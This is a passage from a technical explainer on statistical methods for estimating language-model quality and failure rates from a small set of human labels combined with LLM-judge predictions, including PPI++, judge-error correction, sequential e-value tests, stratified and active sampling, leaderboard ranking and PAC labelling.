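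A metric that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save many labels. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find translation errors, ranked the English–Chinese systems about as well as CometKiwi, but its Saving Ratio was 0.090, less than half of CometKiwi's. Scoring errors on individual translations cancel out when a metric averages over a thousand inputs to rank systems, but they reduce the correlation that PPI++ relies on. These metrics date from 2023 or earlier, so newer LLM judges may save more.

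Having people score both systems on the same inputs can matter more than the choice of metric, and it was better than using separate inputs in nearly all cases. On the Chinese–English data, separate inputs increased the variance of the comparison by an average of 128% with human scores alone and 102% with predictions. On the English–Chinese data, the increases were 16% and 11%.

Gao and colleagues also found in simulations that, when labels were few, the standard test based on PPI++ could report a difference between equally good systems too often. They suggest a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences and checks how often the result is as large as the one observed. This test is more reliable with few labels but less likely to detect a real difference. It also assumes that the human and metric differences are spread symmetrically around their averages.

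### Using only some of the predictions

PPI++ applies the same λ to every prediction, even if the predictor is good on some items and bad on others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes filtered PPI, which drops predictions likely to be unhelpful. It removes them from both the labelled and the unlabelled averages in the correction, so the two averages still match in expectation and the estimate remains unbiased for any filter fixed in advance. The human average still uses every label.

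The filter keeps an item if its prediction and its expected true score are on the same side of their averages. One of the paper's simulations has four equally common types of item, with expected scores of −2, −1, 5 and 10, which average 3. One predictor gives these types −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the filter keeps only the first and last types. This raises ρ² from about 0.09 to about 0.73.

The paper applies the method to human preferences between chatbot answers, using the GPT-5.2 judge that agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons. A classifier trained on the labelled comparisons predicts where the judge is likely to agree with people, and the method uses the judge's predictions only there. Suppose preferences are coded as +1 and −1, each answer wins about half the time, and the judge's mistakes are balanced. If the judge were equally reliable everywhere, its ρ² would be (2 × 0.6834 − 1)²,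 or about 0.13. If it instead agreed with people on 85% of one half of the comparisons and about 52% of the other half, ignoring its predictions on the second half would raise ρ² to about 0.24. Filtering would not raise ρ² if the judge were equally reliable everywhere.

The team has to learn the filter from its labels, so small samples are a problem again. The paper's method uses every label for both the filter and the estimate by leaving out one label at a time, but its efficiency guarantee holds only in large samples. In simulations with 50 to 500 labels, filtered PPI had smaller errors than PPI++ throughout. The filter is hardest to learn when many items are close to the boundary between helpful and unhelpful predictions.

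Filtering can beat the limit described earlier because it uses information about the items as well as the predictions. But a team with that information may have the simpler option of ignoring the predictor and estimating a separate average for each type of item. In the simulation with four types, this would save about 96% of the labels. Filtered PPI is more useful when items don't fall into a few known types and the team has enough labels to learn where its judge makes errors, but not enough to fit a better predictor.

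## Showing that a failure rate is below a limit

Suppose the team will release the model only if fewer than 1% of its answers are failures, meaning answers that contain dangerous advice. If the team labels 500 answers and releases the model when the observed failure rate is below 1%, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 44% of the time.

A safety test therefore starts by assuming that the model is not safe enough. If p is the true failure rate and L is the limit, the null hypothesis is

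H₀: p ≥ L

The model passes only if the team can reject this hypothesis based on the data. The test can go wrong by passing a model that is over the limit or by failing one that is under it. The team sets the chance of the first error in advance, usually at 5%. The test's power is the chance that it passes a model that is under the limit.

### Human labels alone

In the simplest test, people label n randomly chosen answers, and the model passes if none of them is a failure. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the chance of finding no failures is at most 0.99ⁿ. This is 5.004% for n = 298 and 4.954% for n = 299, so 299 labels with no failures show that the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. Any other small limit L requires about 3/L labels at the same confidence, or roughly 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

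Models with failure rates below the limit often don't pass this test. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting no failures in 299 labels. One that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. The team can allow one failure if it labels 473 answers, or two if it labels 628. To give the model with a 0.5% failure rate an 80% chance of passing, the team needs just over 1,900 labels and can allow 12 failures.

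The team must choose one of these plans before it starts. Suppose it instead labels 299 answers, continues to 473 if it finds a failure, and continues to 628 if it finds a second. A model exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing under any single plan, but about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three points.

### Why the usual interval fails

The figures above come from exact binomial probabilities. The more common method treats the observed rate as normally distributed, which works badly when failures are few. With no failures, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/n) = 0, so the confidence interval has no width and the model passes however few labels were collected.

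With 300 labels and one failure, the observed rate and its standard error are both 0.33%. The normal method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.33% + 1.645 × 0.33%, or 0.88%, so the model passes, but the exact upper bound is about 1.6%. Because the normal method passes a model with zero or one failures, a model exactly at the limit would pass about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested 95% intervals based on the normal approximation, using simulated benchmarks whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a better approximation whose width is never zero. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for general use.

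A safety test has to limit the error at one particular failure rate, not on average over many rates. The Wilson method would pass a model after 268 labels with no failures, but a model exactly at the 1% limit has a 6.8% chance of producing that result. The exact method keeps this chance below 5%.

### Correcting a judge's flags

An LLM judge can check all 10,000 answers, but the share it flags is not the failure rate. Because the judge is now looking for failures, its sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it leaves alone. The flagged share q contains both real failures and false alarms:

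q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and 1% of answers are failures, the judge correctly flags 0.8% of all answers and wrongly flags 4.95%, so q is 5.75%. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.0575 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.01.

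The team has to estimate the judge's error rates, and at low failure rates the result depends heavily on specificity. The formula gives 2.3% if the team estimates specificity at 0.96, but −0.3% if it estimates 0.94. An error of 0.01 in specificity therefore moves the estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate itself. Sensitivity matters much less, since estimating it at 0.90 instead of 0.80 changes the result only from 1% to 0.88%. In general, a small error in specificity moves the estimate by (1 − p)/J times that error, and a small error in sensitivity by −p/J times, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

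Measuring a specificity of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.01 requires 475 labelled safe answers (0.95 × 0.05/0.01²). A random sample of about 480 answers would contain that many, along with about five failures. Estimating the failure rate directly from those 480 labels gives a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. Using them instead to correct the judge's flags on the other 9,520 answers gives a standard error of 1.38 points.

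### Why rare failures shrink the saving

PPI makes better use of those labels because it also uses the number of failures among them. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for the same judge with 480 labelled answers and 9,520 judged ones.

| True failure rate | Share of flags that are failures | ρ² | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 0.58 | 1.98 | 1.77 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
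| 10% | 64% | 0.46 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 0.43 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its flags become less informative as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 10%, nearly two thirds of the flagged answers are real failures. At 1%, six out of seven are false alarms. By the rule of thumb in Chen and colleagues' power analysis, PPI++ saves about 46% of the labels in the first case and 10% in the second. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would save about 1%.

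Fewer false alarms would help more than fewer missed failures. At a failure rate of 1%, raising the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 increases ρ² from 0.10 to 0.35. Catching every failure while specificity stays at 0.95 would increase ρ² only to 0.16.

The last three columns are in the order that theory predicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples, Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than PPI for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ does at least as well as PPI because its weight is adjustable.

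The paper also compares the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96, wide enough to cover most possible win rates. The win rates were all near 50%, and the paper's simulations did not include rates below 10%, so its measurements provide little evidence about rare failures.

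### Testing with estimated error rates

*Noisy but Valid* turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. It converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags:

L′ = (1 − specificity) + J × L

For the judge above and a limit of 1%, L′ is 5.75%. The model passes if the flagged share is below L′ by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the flagged share and in the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. For a 5% error, the margin is 1.645 times their combined standard error.

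If the error rates estimated from 480 labels are exactly right, the margin is 1.7 points, so a model passes only if the judge flags less than about 4% of its answers. But the judge flags 5% of safe answers, so even a model that never fails would not pass, although it would always pass the test that uses only human labels.

The paper derives the condition under which its test has more power than a test using human labels alone, assuming plenty of judged answers. When the model's failure rate is close to the limit, the condition reduces to ρ² > 1/2. The judge above meets it for failure rates from about 12.5% to about 67%. Lee and colleagues reach an equivalent condition for Rogan–Gladen estimates. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction doesn't help at any failure rate unless both are above about 0.85. When both are 0.95, the correction helps only for failure rates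 between about 6% and 94%, and when both are 0.99, only between about 1% and 99%.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where judging is easier. PPI++ doesn't need to meet this condition, since it can help at any ρ² above zero once there are enough labels to estimate its weight. In *Noisy but Valid*'s experiments, tests based on PPI usually had more power than the paper's own test, especially with poor judges. *Noisy but Valid* still argues that its approach is useful for showing why a judge does or doesn't help.

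The paper's abstract also claims to control the chance of a wrong pass in finite samples, but its theorem bounds that chance by the chosen 5% plus an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. One of those sample sizes is the number of labelled failures. With five labelled failures, the error may not be small, and with none, the sensitivity estimate is zero divided by zero. The paper acknowledges that its normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggests exact bounds as future work.

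The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend avoids this collapse by adding one imaginary flagged answer and one imaginary unflagged answer to each group of labels. In their simulations, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. But those simulations used 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled non-failures. At a 1% failure rate, a team sampling at random would have to label about 10,000 answers to find 100 failures.

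### Constraining the judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more from a small number of labels by ruling out implausible error rates. They use maximum likelihood to find the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) that together make the observed labels and flags most probable. Without constraints, this is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples, but they restrict the sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges estimated from the labels. Each range is a 75% credible interval, so it should contain the true value about three quarters of the time.

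The constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods in tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

If the constraints are wrong, more data doesn't remove the bias they cause. The paper proves this for the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes the judge's error rates at single values. For example, if the evaluator fixes the false-alarm rate at 6% when it is really 5%, and has 20 judged answers for every human label, the estimate for a model with a true failure rate of 1% settles at about 0.4%. A model exactly at a 1% limit would then appear to be well below it. For small errors of equal size, an error in the false-alarm rate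 shifts the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an error in sensitivity, where p is the true failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 99 times as much.

The ranges that Shen and colleagues use become narrower around the true values as labels accumulate, so they are less dangerous than a fixed guess. But the paper's theory doesn't cover ranges built from the same labels that the likelihood uses. The method also doesn't bound the chance of passing a model that is over the limit. It only produces an estimate, so it is better suited to tracking a failure rate than to certifying that one is low.

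### Reusing error rates from another model

Most of the uncertainty in the Rogan–Gladen estimate comes from estimating the judge's error rates. If the team knew those rates exactly, the standard error at a 1% failure rate would fall from 1.38 points to 0.32, below the 0.45 from human labels alone. *Noisy but Valid* calls the difference between estimating the rates and knowing them exactly the oracle gap. One way to reduce it is to estimate the rates once, on a large set of human labels, and reuse them for every new model.

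Rogan–Gladen can use labels from an older model if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same and only the failure rate changes. Suppose the older model failed 5% of the time and the new one fails 1% of the time. Rogan–Gladen gives 1% for the new model. PPI gives 2%, because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same for both models, but that average depends on how common failures are. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its higher variance.

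But one model's answers may be easier to judge than another's. Suppose the judge's specificity was 0.95 on the old model and is 0.96 on the new one, and the new model fails 2% of the time. The judge flags 5.52% of the new answers, and correcting with the old specificity gives an estimated failure rate of 0.7%. The new model therefore appears to be under the 1% limit, although it fails at twice that rate. Judging more answers doesn't correct the error, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate.

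Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing error rates between models can cause a bias proportional to 1/J, which is larger for weaker judges. Fiedler tested this on answers to MMLU-Pro questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma's mathematics answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, compared with 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. In one biology comparison, the corrected estimate ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

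Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since the interval may be wide. For the judge above, measuring a difference in specificity with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 3,800 labelled safe answers from each model, while the test with human labels alone needs 299 labelled answers.

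### Tests that can stop at any time

PPI++ needs neither assumption about the judge, only that the labeled answers are a random sample of all the answers. But its usual interval relies on the same normal approximation that fails for human labels. If none of the labeled answers is a failure, PPI++ gives the judge zero weight. The estimated failure rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the model passes no matter how few answers were labeled.

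E-values, the same kind of evidence as the e-variables used earlier for selection, provide a test that is valid for any number of labels and lets the team stop whenever it likes. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, use a kind that works like a gambler's wealth. In this test, the gambler starts with 1 and bets that the model is safe. For each labelled answer, the wealth is multiplied by

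1 + λ(L − Y)

where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe answer, and λ is the size of the bet. If the failure rate is at or above the limit, the gambler can't expect to make money. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The team can check after every label and pass the model as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

With L = 1%, the largest possible bet is λ = 1/0.99. Each safe answer then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, so 299 safe answers in a row bring it to 20, as in the fixed test, but a single failure permanently reduces it to zero. With λ = 0.5, a safe answer increases the wealth by 0.5% and a failure roughly halves it. Reaching 20 now takes 601 safe answers if there are no failures, and about 137 more for each failure. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the wealth takes roughly 1,900 labels on average to reach 20.

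*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses the same kind of bet to decide when a language model may act on its outputs. It tracks a separate betting wealth for each candidate score threshold and bounds the chance of certifying a threshold before it is safe.

Csillag and colleagues also show how predictions can replace some of the labels. For every answer, the wealth first changes according to the judge's verdict. People then label a random share of the answers, and each label corrects the effect of the verdict on that answer. The correction is divided by the chance that a person would label the answer. On average, this removes the effect of the judge's mistakes, so the test is valid for any judge. The team can improve its predictor during the test, as long as it uses only past labels.

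People must label a minimum share of the answers, because a scaled-up correction must never push the wealth below zero. With L = 1% and λ = 0.5, that minimum is 49.8%. With λ = 0.1, it is only about 10%, but each safe answer adds so little wealth that the test needs about 3,000 of them. Either way, a model that never fails needs about 300 human labels to pass, even with a perfect judge. Csillag and colleagues report cost reductions of 100 to 1,000 times in other applications, but here the judge cannot reduce the number of human labels below the 299 needed without it.

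The predictions can still help with a model that sometimes fails. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a perfect judge and small bets would reduce the average number of human labels from roughly 1,900 to a little over 600, although the judge would have to check more than 6,000 answers.

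## Choosing which items people label

In most of the methods so far, the team's readers label a random sample, and the team uses the predicted scores only afterwards. But the team has those scores before anyone reads an answer, so it can also use them to choose which answers to label.

### Sampling within score groups

The simplest design is stratified sampling. The team sorts the answers into groups (strata) by predicted score and labels a random sample from each group, in proportion to the group's size. It then weights each group's human average by the group's share of all answers:

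θ̂ = Σ (Nₕ/N) × (mean of A over the labelled answers in group h)

Here Nₕ is the number of answers in group h and N is the total.

Suppose a team has 200 labels and uses the earlier judge, which passes 69% of the answers. The readers would accept 91.3% of the answers the judge passes and 22.6% of those it rejects, or 70% overall. A simple random sample would contain 138 passed answers on average, but it could easily contain 145, which would raise the expected acceptance rate in the sample to 72.4%. Labeling exactly 138 passed answers and 62 rejected ones removes this source of error. That leaves only the variance within the two groups, which is 52% of the total, so the standard error falls from 3.2 percentage points to 2.3. PPI++ with the best possible λ gets about the same result, but this method doesn't require the team to estimate λ.

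The team doesn't have to trust the judge either. The judge's verdicts only determine which group an answer belongs to, and all the labels in the estimate come from people. If the judge passed answers at random, the readers would accept about 70% of each group, and the standard error would be 3.2 points, the same as without grouping.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this design against more complicated ones in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took datasets fully labelled by people, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the items each method selected. They repeated this thousands of times to measure how far the estimates fell from the true average.

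Three of the datasets contain human preferences between pairs of answers: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two LLM judges, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored every pair in both orders. Chatbot Arena has two targets to estimate, an average preference and a difference between two averages, and the other two datasets have one each, so there are eight combinations of target and judge. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. People marked whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic score, AutoAIS, estimated the same thing.

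In the main experiments, the methods could select a quarter of the items for people to label. Without score groups, the mean squared error on the preference data was 7% to 62% higher than with ten groups. For one AttributedQA system, it was almost three times as high. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, the advantage of grouping disappeared, so it came from the information in the scores.

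### Adding a correction within each group

A team can also apply PPI++ inside each group. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination StratPPI. Each group gets its own λ, which helps when a judge is reliable on some kinds of question and unreliable on others. The paper's example contrasts a question about the capital of France with one about the best way to cook a hamburger.

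Suppose half the team's questions are of each kind, with the same average score and the same variance of labels and predictions. The judge's correlation with the readers is 0.9 on the first kind and 0.1 on the second. A single λ would be 0.5, giving an estimate with 75% of the variance it would have from labels alone. Using separate values of 0.9 and 0.1 would lower that to 59%. Fisch and colleagues prove that when estimating averages from large samples, StratPPI never has higher variance than PPI++.

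But their comparison is with PPI++ on ungrouped data, so much of the benefit may come from the grouping. Liu and colleagues measured how much correction adds once the team has grouped answers by score. They calculated the best fixed linear correction for each of ten groups using all the human labels, which a real evaluator would not have. Even this reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. When they estimated the correction from the sampled labels, with ridge regression to keep it stable, the results ranged from 2.5% better than no correction to 0.5% worse.

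This is because answers in the same narrow group have nearly the same score, so the scores can explain little of the remaining variation. With the team's pass-or-fail judge, all the scores in a group are identical, so there is nothing to correct. Curved corrections cut the error on the preference data by 3% to 38% without score groups, but for the same reason they made almost no difference with ten groups. StratPPI should therefore be most useful when there are few groups, or when the team forms them by topic instead of by score.

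Using more groups can increase the error. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten score groups in each of four task categories make 40 groups, and 30 of them get only two labels. With the Qwen judge, five score groups per category gave a lower error than ten. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten groups, or fewer if labels are very scarce.

### More labels where human scores vary

Proportional sampling spends as many labels on a group where readers accept everything as on an equally large group where they accept half. Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey sampling, instead makes the number of labels in group h proportional to

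Nₕ × Sₕ

where Sₕ is the standard deviation of the human scores in the group. For the team's judge, Sₕ is 0.28 among passed answers and 0.42 among rejected ones. The rule moves 18 of the 200 labels to the rejected group, for a split of 120 and 80, and reduces the variance by about 4%.

The gain can be much larger, but the team doesn't know Sₕ before labelling and has to guess it from the predictions. For yes-or-no labels, Liu and colleagues used s(1 − s) as the variance, where s is the group's average predicted score. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems compared with proportional sampling. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase on AttributedQA, and from a 7.1% reduction to a 3.9% increase on the preference data.

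The rule depends on how well the scores predict where human labels vary. For the system with the largest reduction, human labels did not vary in the five lowest-scoring groups, so the labels moved out of those groups were more useful elsewhere. For the system with the largest increase, the rule cut the top group's labels from 25 to five because its scores were close to 1, although people had accepted only 77% of its answers. With 100 answers in the group, the cut multiplied its contribution to the variance by more than six.

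Overconfident scores are therefore especially risky. When Liu and colleagues made the predicted probabilities more extreme, for example by turning 0.8 into 0.94, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations. Making the probabilities less extreme, so that 0.8 became 0.67, lowered the error in 20.

### A labelling probability for each answer

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, apply the same idea to individual items. Answer i gets its own probability πᵢ of being labelled, which is higher where the predictor seems less certain. The estimate is

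θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [Âᵢ + (Aᵢ − Âᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where ξᵢ is 1 if people label the answer and 0 if they don't. An answer with a 2% chance of being labelled stands in for 50 like it, so its prediction error counts 50 times. Since ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, as long as every πᵢ is above zero. If all the probabilities are equal, this is ordinary PPI.

The variance is

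Var(θ̂) = (1/N) × {Var(A) + E[(A − Â)² × (1/π − 1)]}

For a fixed expected number of labels, the variance of the estimate is lowest when π, an item's probability of being labeled, is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error on that item. Zrnic and Candès approximate this square root with a model trained to predict the size of the error or, for yes-or-no labels, with the classifier's uncertainty.

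Suppose the team has the budget for 500 labels for its 10,000 answers, so the average probability of labeling an answer is 5%. Half the answers are easy and half are hard, and the judge is wrong on 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. The square roots of these error rates are 0.1 and 0.5, so a hard answer should be five times as likely to be labeled as an easy one, with probabilities of 8.3% and 1.7%. Compared with giving every answer the same probability, this lowers the standard error from 1.64 percentage points to 1.37, about as much as adding 40% more labels would.

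Now suppose the judge's confidence in the easy answers is close to 100%, and the team gives each of them only a 0.1% chance of being labelled. The judge is wrong on 50 of the 5,000 easy answers. In about 95% of runs, the readers see none of those 50, and the confidence interval shows no sign of a problem. In the other 5%, they see at least one, and each error they find is divided by 0.001, which moves the estimate by ten percentage points. The standard error is 2.5 points, much larger than with random labelling.

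Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing in uniform sampling. If the team averages the bad probabilities with a flat 5%, each easy answer has a 2.55% chance of being labeled and each hard one has a 7.45% chance. A mistake on an easy answer then moves the estimate by only 0.4 points, and the standard error falls to 1.40, close to the best possible.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose the mixture of uniform and active sampling. They estimate the predictor's errors from older labels or a first batch. Since these estimates may be wrong, they allow for inaccuracy in them, up to a set size, and choose the mixture with the lowest estimated variance in the worst case. They prove that using the best mixture is never worse than uniform or purely active sampling, but only in large samples and only if the team's estimate of the best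 mixture becomes accurate. In one of their tests, on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate, a predictor trained on little data made active sampling less precise than uniform sampling, while the robust version was more precise than both.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues introduced active testing, a forerunner of active inference, in 2021 to estimate a fixed model's average loss. The method picks test items one at a time, favours those with a large expected loss, and reweights the results to remove the bias this causes. In 2022, the same group introduced active surrogate estimators, which replace the reweighting with a second model fitted to the losses measured so far and average its predictions over the whole pool. This avoids huge weights, but any bias in the second model carries over into the estimate.

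Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save over 80% of the labels that random sampling without predictions would need. Liu and colleagues used a stricter comparison. On AttributedQA, their adaptation of robust active sampling had a lower error than its uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple grouped average for only four. A version of the original method with a hard cap on labels beat the grouped average for seven. On the preference data, neither method clearly beat the grouped average with the same nominal budget. The groups apparently already captured most of what the scores could contribute to sampling. Choosing items by active testing within the groups didn't help consistently either.

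Active methods also make it harder to stick to a budget, because they fix only the expected number of labels. The robust version went over its budget of 250 labels in about 48% of runs, although it averaged almost exactly 250.

### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A team that doesn't trust its judge's confidence can label a few answers in every group first, see where the labels vary, and divide the remaining budget accordingly. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of their labels on such a pilot. They then gave more of the remaining labels to groups where the gap between human and predicted scores varied more. They took a square root to reduce the effect of differences between groups that might be due to chance.

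Averaging the pilot labels with the later ones can bias the estimate, because the pilot results determine how many more labels the team collects. Suppose readers would accept 80% of the answers in a group, and the pilot contains five of them. If the readers accept all five, the group looks uniform and the team labels only five more. Otherwise it labels 20 more. The pilot therefore makes up half of the group's labels when all five answers are accepted, but only a fifth when any are rejected. Over many repetitions, the average of all the labels comes to 82%, two points too high. On AttributedQA, this kind of bias in the overall estimate reached 1.83 points. Liu and colleagues also tried unbiased ways of combining the labels, but these usually had larger errors.

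With all labels averaged within each group, allocations learned only from the pilot had a higher error than allocations based only on the predicted scores for all 19 AttributedQA systems. Liu and colleagues then regularised the learned allocation by averaging its label counts with the score-based ones. This averaged allocation had a lower error than the score-based one for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4%. On the preference data, it had a lower error in only one of eight configurations, by 1.4%. A team with a new dataset would have no obvious way to know which result to expect.

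The confidence intervals were also too narrow. For the regularised allocation, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88.09% to 93.54% of runs, depending on the system. Bias was only part of the cause, since coverage was still between 84.97% and 92.99% with one of the unbiased combinations and the original learned allocation. The estimated variance was correct on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true value, because a few very large estimates offset many small ones.

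Fixing the allocation before labelling starts is safer if the team needs an interval, but each group still needs enough labels. In one AttributedQA test with 100 labels and a fixed score-based allocation, 95% intervals covered the true value only 85.53% of the time.

### Why lower errors can worsen a ranking

A design that estimates most systems more accurately can still be less reliable for identifying the best one. Liu and colleagues ranked the 19 AttributedQA systems using 250 labels for each. Score-based allocation had a lower error than proportional sampling for 13 of the systems, but it led to the correct winner in 97.21% of runs, compared with 99.07% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, it led to the wrong winner in 14.21% of runs, compared with 10.10% for proportional sampling.

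Much of the explanation is that the best system was one of the six whose error increased. Its error rose by 51%, and picking a winner depends heavily on the estimate for that system. Labelling the same questions for both systems also makes some errors cancel out, as in the translation comparisons, but fewer cancel out when each system has its own allocation.

The best way to choose items also depends on what the team wants from the ranking. The regularised pilot allocation picked the best system in 99.40% of runs. It put 5.99% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.68% for proportional sampling, but was slightly worse at identifying the top three systems.

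### Ranking models from adaptively chosen comparisons

Public leaderboards also choose which models to compare based on the votes so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform where each user submits a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one. The platform might compare the leading models more often, because their order matters most. More precision would be useful, since in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have had any rank from 1 to 29.

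The rankings use Bradley–Terry scores, which give each model i a strength βᵢ. The probability that model i beats model j is

1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

so a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of the time. Real preferences rarely fit this formula exactly, and the fitted strengths then depend on which pairs people compared most often. Two platforms with identical users could end up with different rankings, however many votes they collected.

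The paper's method, PP-Rank, divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would show that pair. It also uses an LLM judge's predictions on prompts without votes, corrected by the human votes as in PPI++. Its confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the prompts come from a stable source, no model always beats another, and the platform's rule for choosing pairs meets these conditions:

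- Every pair always has at least some minimum probability of being shown.
- The probabilities settle down over time.
- The platform chooses the pair before it knows anything about that user's vote beyond the prompt and past data.

The platform also has to record the probabilities, because the weights depend on them. Ten models make 45 pairs. If the platform picks any pair at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks a pair from the current top five, a pair outside the top five has a 0.22% chance of appearing and a weight of 450. A pair within the top five has a weight of about 11. The large weights on rare pairs add a lot of variance, just as confident mistakes do in active inference. A good judge reduces this variance because the weights multiply smaller errors.

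Sargent and colleagues simulated 10,000 votes on answers from ten models, with another 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed. The table shows, for the worst of the 45 pairs of models, how often nominal 90% intervals for the difference in strength contained the true value.

| How the platform picks pairs (10% always at random) | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
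|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the current top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Favouring closely matched models | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

The unweighted methods worked only under the 2024 rule, which shows pairs almost equally often. PP-Rank's coverage was similar to that of weighted human votes alone, and its mean squared error was 30% to 36% lower. In a separate test, the platform focused on models that might still be the best. PP-Rank correctly certified the top model in 74% of runs, compared with 52% for weighted votes alone.

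The "human" votes in these experiments came from a reward model, a program that scores answers, because the dataset has no human comparisons. The coverage figures are good evidence that the weighting works. The gains in precision, however, depend on how well the judge predicts the voters, and real people may be harder to predict than a reward model. Sargent and colleagues also prove that a judge cannot fully replace the random comparisons. If voters' preferences are noisy and the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can gain precision at the usual rate as votes accumulate.

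## Letting predicted scores stand in for human labels

Sometimes every item needs a label, for example because the team plans to publish its 10,000 answers as a benchmark. The judge from the earlier example could label them all, but it would get 13% of them wrong. The team could instead use the judge's labels where its confidence is high and have people label the rest, which is cheaper than having people label everything. The difficulty is deciding how high the confidence must be.

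### PAC labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use a random sample of human labels to make that decision. The team first chooses ε, the largest share of wrong labels it will accept in the finished dataset, and δ, the chance it will accept of exceeding ε. PAC labelling then has five steps:

1. The machine gives every item a label and an uncertainty score U.
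2. People label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible threshold u, the team counts the sampled items that have U ≤ u and a wrong machine label. It divides this count by the size of the whole sample.
4. The team computes an upper confidence bound, at level 1 − δ, for each of these shares.
5. Starting from the lowest uncertainty, the team finds the first u at which the bound exceeds ε. The machine labels everything below that point, and people label everything else.

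The share in step 3 estimates how many errors the machine would leave in the whole dataset if it labelled every item up to u:

L(u) = (number of items with U ≤ u and a wrong machine label) / (number of items in the dataset)

The human-labelled items add no errors because the method treats human labels as correct.

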